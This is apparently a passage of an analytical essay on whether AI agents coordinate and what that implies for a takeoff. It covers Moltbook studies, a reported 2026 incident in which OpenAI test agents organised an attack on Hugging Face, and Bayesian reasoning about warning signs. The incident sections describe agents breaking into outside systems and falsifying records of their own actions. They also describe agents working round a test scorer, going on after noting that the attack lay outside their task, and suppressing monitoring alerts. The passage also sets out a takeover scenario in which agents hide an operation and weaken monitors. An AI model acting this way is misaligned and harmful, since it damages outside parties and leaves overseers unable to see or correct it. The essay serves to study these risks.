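A second test is how deep discussions go. A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. In Holtz's data the average depth was 1.07, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6 per cent of discussions never went past depth 1, and that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts.

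Only 13.2 per cent of the discussions De Marzo and colleagues examined were completely flat, which seems to conflict with Zerhoudi and colleagues' finding. But De Marzo and colleagues looked at discussions with at least 25 comments, whereas the typical one in Zerhoudi and colleagues' sample had two commenters. A single reply to a comment also stops a discussion from being completely flat. Half of the discussions in De Marzo and colleagues' data went no deeper than three levels, and extra comments made them wider but not much deeper. Zerhoudi and colleagues may also overstate the flatness somewhat, because their main download missed some nested replies.

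Depth is only a rough guide to whether agents respond to one another. Two agents could exchange many empty compliments, or one could read a useful comment and act on it without replying. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge whether comments supported, contradicted or rephrased what they replied to. It classified 64.6 per cent as having no such connection, 34.2 per cent as support and only 0.01 per cent as contradiction. The model was trained on human debates and social media, so it may miss other kinds of response, such as a "welcome" under an introduction, which answers the post without making an argument.

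They also report that half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and they sometimes treat this as evidence that the agents didn't read the posts they were answering. But a language model can read a post and write a reply within seconds, as they acknowledge elsewhere, so the speed shows that the commenting was automated but not much more.

### Whether contact changed what agents wrote

Agents might influence one another even if they exchange few replies. Li and colleagues looked for such influence in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar lists. This let them measure whether an agent's later posts had moved closer to something it had encountered.

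The researchers first tested whether agents learned from votes. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. An agent that responded to approval should then have written posts more like its popular ones and less like its unpopular ones.

An agent's subjects may drift for reasons other than votes, so the researchers tested what the measure would show if votes had no effect. They randomly shuffled the scores among the first ten posts and repeated the calculation. This kept the posts and their order but broke any link between a post's content and its score. If votes matter, the real data should show more movement towards popular posts than the shuffled data, but the two results overlapped almost completely.

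This is good evidence that votes didn't steer the agents, but votes may be a poor test of whether agents respond to one another. More than half of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger sample received no upvotes, so an agent's "popular" and "unpopular" posts may often have had nearly the same score. An agent also can't learn from votes unless something leads it to check them.

The second test examined whether exposure to a post changed what an agent wrote later. When an agent commented on a post, Li and colleagues compared up to 20 posts it had written before the comment with up to 20 it wrote afterwards, and measured whether the later ones were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. They repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on, because if everyone starts discussing a security breach on Tuesday, an agent's posts will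 move closer to all the other posts about it, whether or not the agent has read them. Again, there was hardly any difference between the results for the posts agents had commented on and the random ones. On average, commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote about later.

I find this the most informative of the Moltbook tests because it tries to remove a common cause rather than only count replies. It could still miss a brief effect. If a post influences only one of an agent's next 20 posts, and raises the similarity of that one from 0.1 to 0.5, the average over all 20 rises by only 0.02. The test also requires a long series of posts from each agent. Li and colleagues found that the most active agents changed their subjects least, so less active agents might have been easier to influence.

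The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. This suggests that the agents had no well-known leaders in common, although the 30 posts without comments may have gone unseen.

An experiment could separate influence from common causes more cleanly. A site could show a post to a random half of its agents and hide it from the rest. Both groups would have the same mix of models, instructions and owners, so any later difference between them would have to come from the post. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a similar experiment on a human platform, in which a single added upvote made further upvotes 32 per cent more likely. None of these studies ran a comparable experiment on Moltbook.

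### Why human-like patterns don't show coordination

De Marzo and colleagues have much more data than the others, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 27 January to 6 October 2026. They found that the agents' collective behaviour resembled people's in many respects. A few posts drew enormous discussions while most drew very little, a few communities attracted most of the posts, and interest in a post faded about as fast as it does on Twitter. One clear difference was that upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in step.

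These patterns are compatible with the findings of low reciprocity because they concern how attention is distributed. They can arise without agents influencing one another's ideas, let alone working towards a shared end.

Fading interest is a good example. Imagine a site where new posts arrive at a steady rate and push older ones down the page, so that a ten-hour-old post is ten times as far down as a one-hour-old post. Suppose that simple programs pick posts to comment on, and that a post's chance of being picked is inversely proportional to its distance from the top. The ten-hour-old post will then get comments at a tenth of the rate. This is close to the pattern that De Marzo and colleagues found, but the programs could produce it by leaving the same comment on every post they pick, without reading any of them.

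The same goes for very unequal popularity. If a site displays posts more prominently once they have votes or comments, small early differences can grow into huge ones, even if the programs don't agree on which posts are good.

Holtz makes a similar point about the network of replies. Agents in its main part were on average fewer than three steps apart, slightly closer than Facebook users in the early 2010s. But short paths can arise in any network with a few long-range links, social or not. On Moltbook, a small number of very busy commenters could provide those links by replying to thousands of agents that never replied to one another. Holtz therefore gives more weight to reciprocity and the depth of discussions.

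Repeated text is no better a sign of coordination. In Holtz's sample, 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates made up 16.1 per cent of all messages. One template promoted a cryptocurrency named after the president. Agents may have copied some templates from one another, but an operator with a script could also post the same text thousands of times.

### What the public data leave out

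All these studies relied on Moltbook's public data, which included posts and comments but not private messages, conversations on other services or the instructions that owners gave their agents. The data also didn't show who had voted for what or which posts an agent had read without commenting. If two agents met on Moltbook and then worked together through a shared file elsewhere, the data might include only one comment.

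Agents' talk of secret languages and private channels doesn't fill this gap. An agent can write about a private channel because it has one, because its owner asked for a science-fiction story, or because the idea is common in its training text. Showing that a channel existed would require its messages or records from the machines involved. The public data can't rule one out either.

The tests also concentrate on what agents wrote on Moltbook, but influence on what they do elsewhere would matter more for a takeoff. An agent might read a post about a better way to run programs, save the method and use it in its owner's work the next day. If it went on posting about the same subjects as before, neither test by Li and colleagues would detect the change. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a study of 39,026 posts on the site, about 18 per cent of which contained language that prompted other agents to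 act. Only records of what the agents did on their own machines could show how many acted on such posts.

The studies of influence also have a weakness on the first check, who is acting. Li et al. assume that every account belongs to an agent acting for itself. If owners chose many of the topics, some of the stubbornness the tests found came from people rather than agents. Holtz and Price et al. are more cautious and say they can't verify who was behind the accounts.

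Agents on Moltbook reacted to one another's posts, often within seconds, but researchers found little sustained conversation and no measurable lasting effect on what the agents wrote about. Coordination requires more than this, because agents must change what they do in response to one another to serve a shared end. Agents have done so elsewhere, so the lack of coordination in Moltbook's public posts is weak evidence about what agents in general can do.

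### Moltbook after its sale to Meta

Meta bought Moltbook after its brief fame. The site is still running but is much quieter than at launch. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, the number of agents active in a week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch period and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. By early October 2026, agents were publishing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were taking part for the first time.

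The decline began early. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked at 33,790 on 11 February and that most agents soon stopped taking part. Of those that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent had gone silent by the last two days of the 40-day sample. The figures don't show whether the change of owner affected the decline.

Meanwhile, AI models kept improving at the steady rate that Epoch AI's index shows, so anyone using Moltbook's traffic to measure AI progress would have wrongly concluded that models were getting worse.

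## Judging what real coordination shows

In July 2026, agents in a security test at OpenAI spent several days adjusting their behaviour in response to one another and working towards a shared goal. Researchers had looked for this kind of coordination on Moltbook and not found it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

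The incident passes both earlier checks, on who was acting and whether the agents responded to one another. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research study its records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They also had the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do next, so they could follow an agent as it read a message and changed its plan, which nobody could do with Moltbook's public data.

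### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into this way. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

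The main board began with an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal software service and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent starts the main message board |
| 9 | A second agent with the same task takes over its notes and starts assigning work |
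| 10 | An agent finds working login details for Hugging Face accounts and posts them on the board |
| 11 | Agents reach Hugging Face's internal systems, and most of those on the board join in |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–20 | OpenAI investigates an alert and finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
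| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |

The agents got in using exposed login details and software flaws, and some falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, and they could have got perfect scores by handing in those answers. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI had not put in place.

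The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find clues about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Platformer corrected its earlier account of the agents' motive based on these findings, but OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The difference matters for anyone designing tests, but the agents were not trying to improve AI on either account.

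The attack lost most of its participants before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped together. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was.

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer before its run ended. The founder gave it a file of notes. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that could be traced to the second agent. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

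Some exchanges meet even a strict definition of coordination. In one, a team of agents had agreed that only one of them should write to a shared file. The file vanished and that agent stopped answering. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked it.

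In another case, an agent wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the idea. The agent that objected was apparently the same one that found the login details for Hugging Face.

Agents also accepted losses for the group. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so coordinators had "recruiters" look for agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. Several did, and some of their runs ended early as a result.

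Even here, agents sometimes behaved alike without influencing one another. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, as one might expect from copies of the same model facing the same problem. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected a seven-minute-old mailbox and decided to adopt the convention. Someone who read only the messages might have concluded that the idea had spread from a single inventor.

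The agents were also poorly organised at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But the agents never found a general way past the scorer in the period studied, and the investigators can't say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

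### What the investigators could not check

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could study and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. The researchers state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

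They had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. So they couldn't rerun it to test whether the agents would organise in the same way if every task were possible, or whether what happened in July was a fluke.

The investigators also couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 agent records themselves, as many were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These analysis agents made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the activity look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable part of their account,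 and the statements about motives deserve more caution.

OpenAI's report covers the months before July and the model's training, which the outside team couldn't examine. But OpenAI was describing its own failure, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check its claims.

### What the incident shows about agents and their supervision

Nobody told the agents to form a group, and OpenAI had tried to stop them from communicating. The incident is therefore strong evidence that hundreds of current agents can organise themselves without a human manager.

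This case is weaker evidence that agents will coordinate in ordinary use. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels and that training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI had also launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Even if it launched only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board made up 6 per cent of them.

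The incident is also strong evidence that agents can pursue a goal their developer didn't intend, and continue even after recognising the problem. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, then carried on. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. A search of all the records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

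OpenAI traces some of this to rewards for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. In preliminary tests after the incident, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. That is reassuring about customers' agents, but not about research models that run without those safeguards.

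The clearest evidence is of weak monitoring. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to another board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded the service they were using to communicate. After finding that the agents had taken control of it, staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't grasped what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

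The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came six days after it ended. The company claims the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hundreds of agents had worked together for days without anyone in charge noticing, so a lack of reports about such groups at other companies doesn't mean there are none.

### Whether a group can do more than its best member

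A takeoff would need groups of agents to be good at research, not just able to organise. We can't tell from the July records whether the board made the agents better at research, because nobody ran the same agents without it. Researchers can make that kind of comparison in laboratory experiments.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if they chose the same one and lost points if they didn't. An agent could remember only its own recent rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a larger group. Whole groups still settled on a single name. So a convention such as the July mailboxes can spread without a leader or a plan, but agreeing on a name requires very little skill.

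In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for agents that take on different, complementary roles. Each agent guessed a number without talking to the others, and the group learned only whether the sum of its guesses was too high or too low. Suppose ten agents' guesses add up to 20 over the target, and each agent lowers its guess by 5. The sum falls by 50, leaving them 30 under. They would hit the target if four agents lowered their guesses and six kept theirs.

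Riedl randomly gave groups of agents one of three kinds of instruction. With plain instructions, the agents showed little sign of complementing one another. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between them, but these served the group's goal only when the agents were also told to think about what the others might do. The July agents had names, known tasks and a board full of news about one another, which may have had a similar effect.

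Other experiments compare teams with individuals. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of agents discuss problems freely when one member knew more than the rest. The teams did worse than their best member alone, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. Members tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

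Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On a financial task that divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

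All four studies used earlier models than the one in the July attack, and none let a thousand agents work for days. The July group also had an advantage that a small discussion team lacks, because some of its experiments ended the run of the agent doing them and only the other agents could use the results. A group can clearly beat its best member at that kind of work. AI research includes both many independent experiments and long chains of dependent decisions, so a large group might speed up some parts and slow down others.

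### Whether the work made later models better

The agents' projects were a form of research into how to cheat on one test. Wijk and colleagues describe projects that include studying the scorer, altering the test and gaining access to more systems, but none to train a better model. The agents also built tools for sharing files and proving who had written a message. These tools helped the group work together, but they didn't change the model's weights, and nothing suggests that OpenAI used them in developing AI.

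Some details in the reports do concern later models. The main research model trained during the weeks when agents had an unofficial message board and internet access, so what the agents did affected its weights, as behaviour in training always does. But by OpenAI's account, the model learned to cheat, to probe its surroundings and to pass on things it shouldn't. Being readier to use a hidden message board doesn't necessarily make a model better at designing its successor.

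OpenAI had also been working on models derived from the research model, but stopped on 25 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model would eventually have contributed to products, for instance by generating training data, because this was outside their scope. To fill this gap, OpenAI would have to disclose which models used the July records or the research model's output, and whether those models became better at AI research as a result.

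The closest case to inheritance between models happened on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an OpenAI system. The second group built on the first group's work, but it gained access rather than ability, and it would have lost that benefit if OpenAI had deleted the files.

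The incident bears indirectly on one objection to a takeoff. Lambert doubted that people could find useful work for 300 or 400 agents at once, and expected models to have the same trouble. In July, hundreds of agents kept finding one another things to do, so coordination now looks like a somewhat smaller obstacle. But much of the work was based on a false belief, and nobody knows how its results compare with the computing power it used. At most, the incident is evidence about one ingredient of a future takeoff.

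### Cotra's estimate and the difference between takeover and takeoff

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compares the incident with the cheating that was publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass, and writes that by comparison it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". After readers questioned the claim, she explained on 30 August that she meant a takeover that begins inside an AI company.

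In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and weaken the systems meant to find it. As the company develops more capable models, the agents recruit them into the group. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gains control of the company and its future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models too. Cotra thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

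Some readers took her to mean that a takeover itself was six months away. One listed possible mechanisms, including superhuman persuasion and a sudden coup by robots, and objected that most of them wouldn't be available so soon. Another reader replied that the six months applied only to the hidden operation. A third suggested a simpler reading of the incident, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task and found it useful to communicate and hide information.

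Cotra agrees that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but argues that they easily could have been if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of a scorer. That is a fair reason for alarm, but "more than 50%" is hard to interpret because the distance has no unit. The number of cooperating agents went from one to over a thousand, while other parts of her scenario hardly appeared. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The July agents also didn't secure their own survival, since most of the important ones vanished when their runs ended. The remaining distance could be much longer than the distance covered, or a more capable model might cross it quickly.

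Even if Cotra is right, her claim is about who controls AI (takeover), not how fast AI improves (takeoff). She judges the jump by the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. All of these could increase without models improving any faster than before. She does expect "extremely rapid advances in capabilities", but she says she continues to expect them, so she didn't infer this forecast from the attack.

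A takeover could happen without a takeoff, and a takeoff could happen under close human control. For example, a hidden group of agents might control a company's systems for five years while its models improved at an ordinary pace. The two become connected in the later steps of Cotra's scenario, where the agents gain influence over AI research. They could then direct the research to their own ends and falsify the measurements that would show people how fast it was progressing. Losing control would therefore make a takeoff harder to recognise, but it wouldn't show that one had begun.

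Other commentators kept to the question of control. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* introduces its interview with her with the line that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, thought in *Import AI 471* that the agents' selflessness made them frightening opponents. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* concludes that AI companies couldn't responsibly handle an intelligence explosion. That claim is about how well prepared the companies are, and it would be just as worrying if an explosion were ten years away.

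### Other incidents and later disclosures

Agents from other companies have behaved similarly, so one unusual model can't fully explain the July attack. The agents that shared an account in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that month are one example, though nothing there approached the scale of OpenAI's message board. The Institute also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so we can calculate how often agents took unsanctioned action in those tests, which was in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent.

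OpenAI's later figures lack such a total. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the number counts losses of control rather than confirmed cyberattacks. Without the number of tests, or the date of each incident, nobody can tell whether such failures are becoming more common or OpenAI is getting better at finding them.

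The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Bonta wants the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the case was reported.

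OpenAI's disclosure about its internal agents bears more directly on Cotra's scenario than the total of 80 does. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

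The July agents were taking a test, whereas these agents were in use inside the company. Weakening the monitoring is an early step in Cotra's path to a takeover, so the disclosure makes that path more plausible. To judge whether it is also relevant to a takeoff, we would need to know what work the agents were doing and whether that work made OpenAI's next models arrive sooner.

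## Weighing an ambiguous sign

Agents might organise themselves during a takeoff, but they might also do so when AI is improving at its usual pace. A report that they have done so should raise a person's estimate of the chance of a takeoff, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows by how much.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 5 per cent probability means odds of 1 to 19. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

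**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a takeoff is under way than if it isn't. Suppose a person starts with a 5 per cent probability of a takeoff, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then hears that agents have been coordinating. If the probability of such a report is 0.9 during a takeoff and 0.6 without one, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 1.5 to 19, or about 7 per cent. A report with a ratio of 10 would give odds of 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent.

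Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 imaginary worlds, 50 have a takeoff. The report appears in 45 of those, and in 570 of the 950 worlds without a takeoff. So 45 of the 615 worlds with a report have a takeoff, or about 7 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table shows how the result changes with the starting probability and the ratio.

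| Probability before the report | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

A likelihood ratio of 1.5 never changes a probability by much. Someone who goes from doubt to near certainty after one report of agents coordinating must be using a much higher ratio, probably without having worked it out.

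The ratio depends mostly on the 0.6. Raising the 0.9 to 1, so that every takeoff produces such a report, raises the result only from 7 to 8 per cent. Halving the 0.6 raises the result to 14 per cent, and cutting the 0.6 to 0.09 raises it to 34 per cent. So anyone drawing a strong conclusion has to argue that agents would rarely coordinate without a takeoff. That is hard to argue when agents are cheap to run and numerous, and at least one company has trained them to work together.

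Vivid details are weaker evidence than they seem. An agent was very unlikely to leave a request for help in one particular software service on 8 July, but that would have been about as unlikely during a takeoff, so the detail doesn't make a takeoff more or less likely. A record of agents improving a program for training models would make a takeoff more likely, because such a record is more probable during one.

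### A hundred places to watch

A striking episode could occur on many public sites, in companies' tests or among businesses' own agents. Suppose there are 100 such places, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a striking episode in a year without a takeoff. The chance of at least one episode somewhere is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. People who hear about it may find it remarkable because they think only of the place where it happened, where the chance was 2 per cent.

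The chance of at least one episode depends heavily on the number of places. It falls to 33 per cent with 20 places, and an episode is practically certain with 500.

Suppose a takeoff would double the chance of an episode at each site to 4 per cent. If an observer chose one site in advance and then saw an episode there, the ratio would be 2. If the observer waited for an episode anywhere, the ratio would be only 0.98 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.13, because an episode would probably occur somewhere with or without a takeoff.

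Counting all the episodes in a year is more informative than reacting to the most striking one. With the same invented chances and a starting probability of 5 per cent, the count would have these effects.

| Episodes in the year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 5.4% |
| 6 | 9.2 | 33% |

A single episode would be reassuring, since an ordinary year would have two on average. The calculation assumes that episodes are independent and that someone has counted them all. But they are likely to cluster, because companies use similar training methods and one company's disclosure may prompt others to search their own records.

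### How one event can look like many

In the summer of 2017, newspapers around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017) traces how the story spread. On 14 July, the technology site Co.Design quoted the researchers and explained that they had decided to make the bots use plain English. Two weeks later, the site Inquisitr reused the bots' odd conversation in a story that compared them to the machines in *The Terminator*. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS.

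A reader who saw the story in five places still had only one piece of evidence. Treating each version as a separate report with a ratio of 1.5 would have given a combined ratio of 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and raised a 5 per cent probability to 29 per cent instead of 7. The later versions were also worse evidence than the first, because they left out the explanation.

People also choose which posts to share. Even if only one post in 10,000 is alarming, a site with 40,000 posts a day will have four alarming ones, and those four will get most of the attention. A reader who sees only screenshots can't tell how many dull posts there were or whether the screenshots are genuine, and some from Moltbook were not.

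Language models may write alarming posts because they were trained on similar text. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, points out that their training data includes a lot of science fiction, so a bot on a site for bots is likely to write what fictional bots say. The models are also trained on sites like Reddit, where people often suggest moving a conversation to private messages. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the Facebook chatbots, told Kahn that the models had no doubt also learned from press coverage of his experiment and were echoing it.

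This explanation makes a post about secret channels quite probable without a takeoff, which pushes the post's ratio towards 1. Neither Kahn nor Batra tested the explanation. A researcher could do so by training a model on text without the science fiction and checking whether it still produces requests for private channels. Even if the explanation is correct, the agents can act on their owners' computers, and Kahn notes that an agent that only imitates a plot could still do real damage.

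### How people settled two earlier alarms

The Facebook bots had to divide two books, a hat and three balls between them. They valued the items differently, and neither knew the other's values. They earned points for a good deal and none if they failed to agree within ten rounds. Nothing rewarded them for writing proper English, so they drifted into a shorthand. One bot might write "i i can i i i everything else", which according to Kahn meant it would take three items and leave the rest.

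The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the reactions. The Sun asked "Are machines taking over?", and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

The researchers settled the matter within days by explaining the mechanism. Batra wrote that agents often find unintuitive ways to maximise their reward, and that invented languages were a research field with decades of publications, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*. A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK (*Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*) that the researchers had stopped the private language because it wasn't what they had set out to study. Outsiders could check the company's account against the research paper, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), which had been public for six weeks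 and whose conclusion listed more varied sentences "without diverging from human language" as a goal for future work.

The bots had in fact departed from English. But bots will probably drift away from English whenever nothing rewards them for using it, whether or not a takeoff is under way, so the drift is almost no evidence for or against one.

Yudkowsky (2017) discusses an older case, computer chess, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Some people had thought that a computer could become world chess champion only with progress towards general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using techniques that were hard to apply to anything else, so people learned more about chess from its win than about progress in AI. Yudkowsky took DeepMind's later success at Go more seriously because the program relied on more general methods.

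In both cases, people could interpret the event once they knew how the machine had done it, which was fairly easy to learn because the designs were public. After the July 2026 attack, even invited investigators couldn't rerun the main model.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky doubts that any sign of advanced AI will settle the argument in time. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when they began to cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He suggests that each student tried to appear calm while looking to the others for a sign that it was all right to be alarmed.

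Yudkowsky notes that smoke under a door is a surer sign of a real fire than an alarm is. What the alarm adds is that people can leave without embarrassment, since they all hear it and know that the others have heard it too. He thinks that AI will produce many warning signs but never one that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to dispute what the signs mean.

Insiders have also misjudged how close a technology was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He oversaw the first one three years later. People outside the leading project will usually know even less than insiders do.

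Bayes' rule supports part of this argument. If two people start with probabilities of 1 and 50 per cent, and agree that a sign has a likelihood ratio of 10, they end up at 9 and 91 per cent. They could agree about the evidence and still want opposite policies. The first person would need a sign with a ratio of about 1,000 to get above 90 per cent.

But the argument is about agreement, so good evidence could still exist. Governments and companies often act on evidence that some experts dispute. There may also be ways to make agreement easier. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and that they could likewise practise responding to a chosen advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one.

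Another way is to commit to predictions beforehand. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. One chose a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent. A few months later, a new method reached about 70. The prediction still held, but because the researcher had stated it in advance, people could see how close it had come to failing.

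The AI researcher Oren Etzioni expects certain signs, which he calls canaries, to give ample warning of human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that this works only if enough time passes between the signs appearing and human-level AI arriving. In a fast takeoff, there might be very little time.

### What silence would show

Fermi's reactor ran in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and people outside the project did not know about it. A takeoff inside a laboratory could go unnoticed in the same way. One of Yudkowsky's critics answered that a lack of evidence for a takeoff is still weak evidence against one, and the calculation gives the strength of that evidence.

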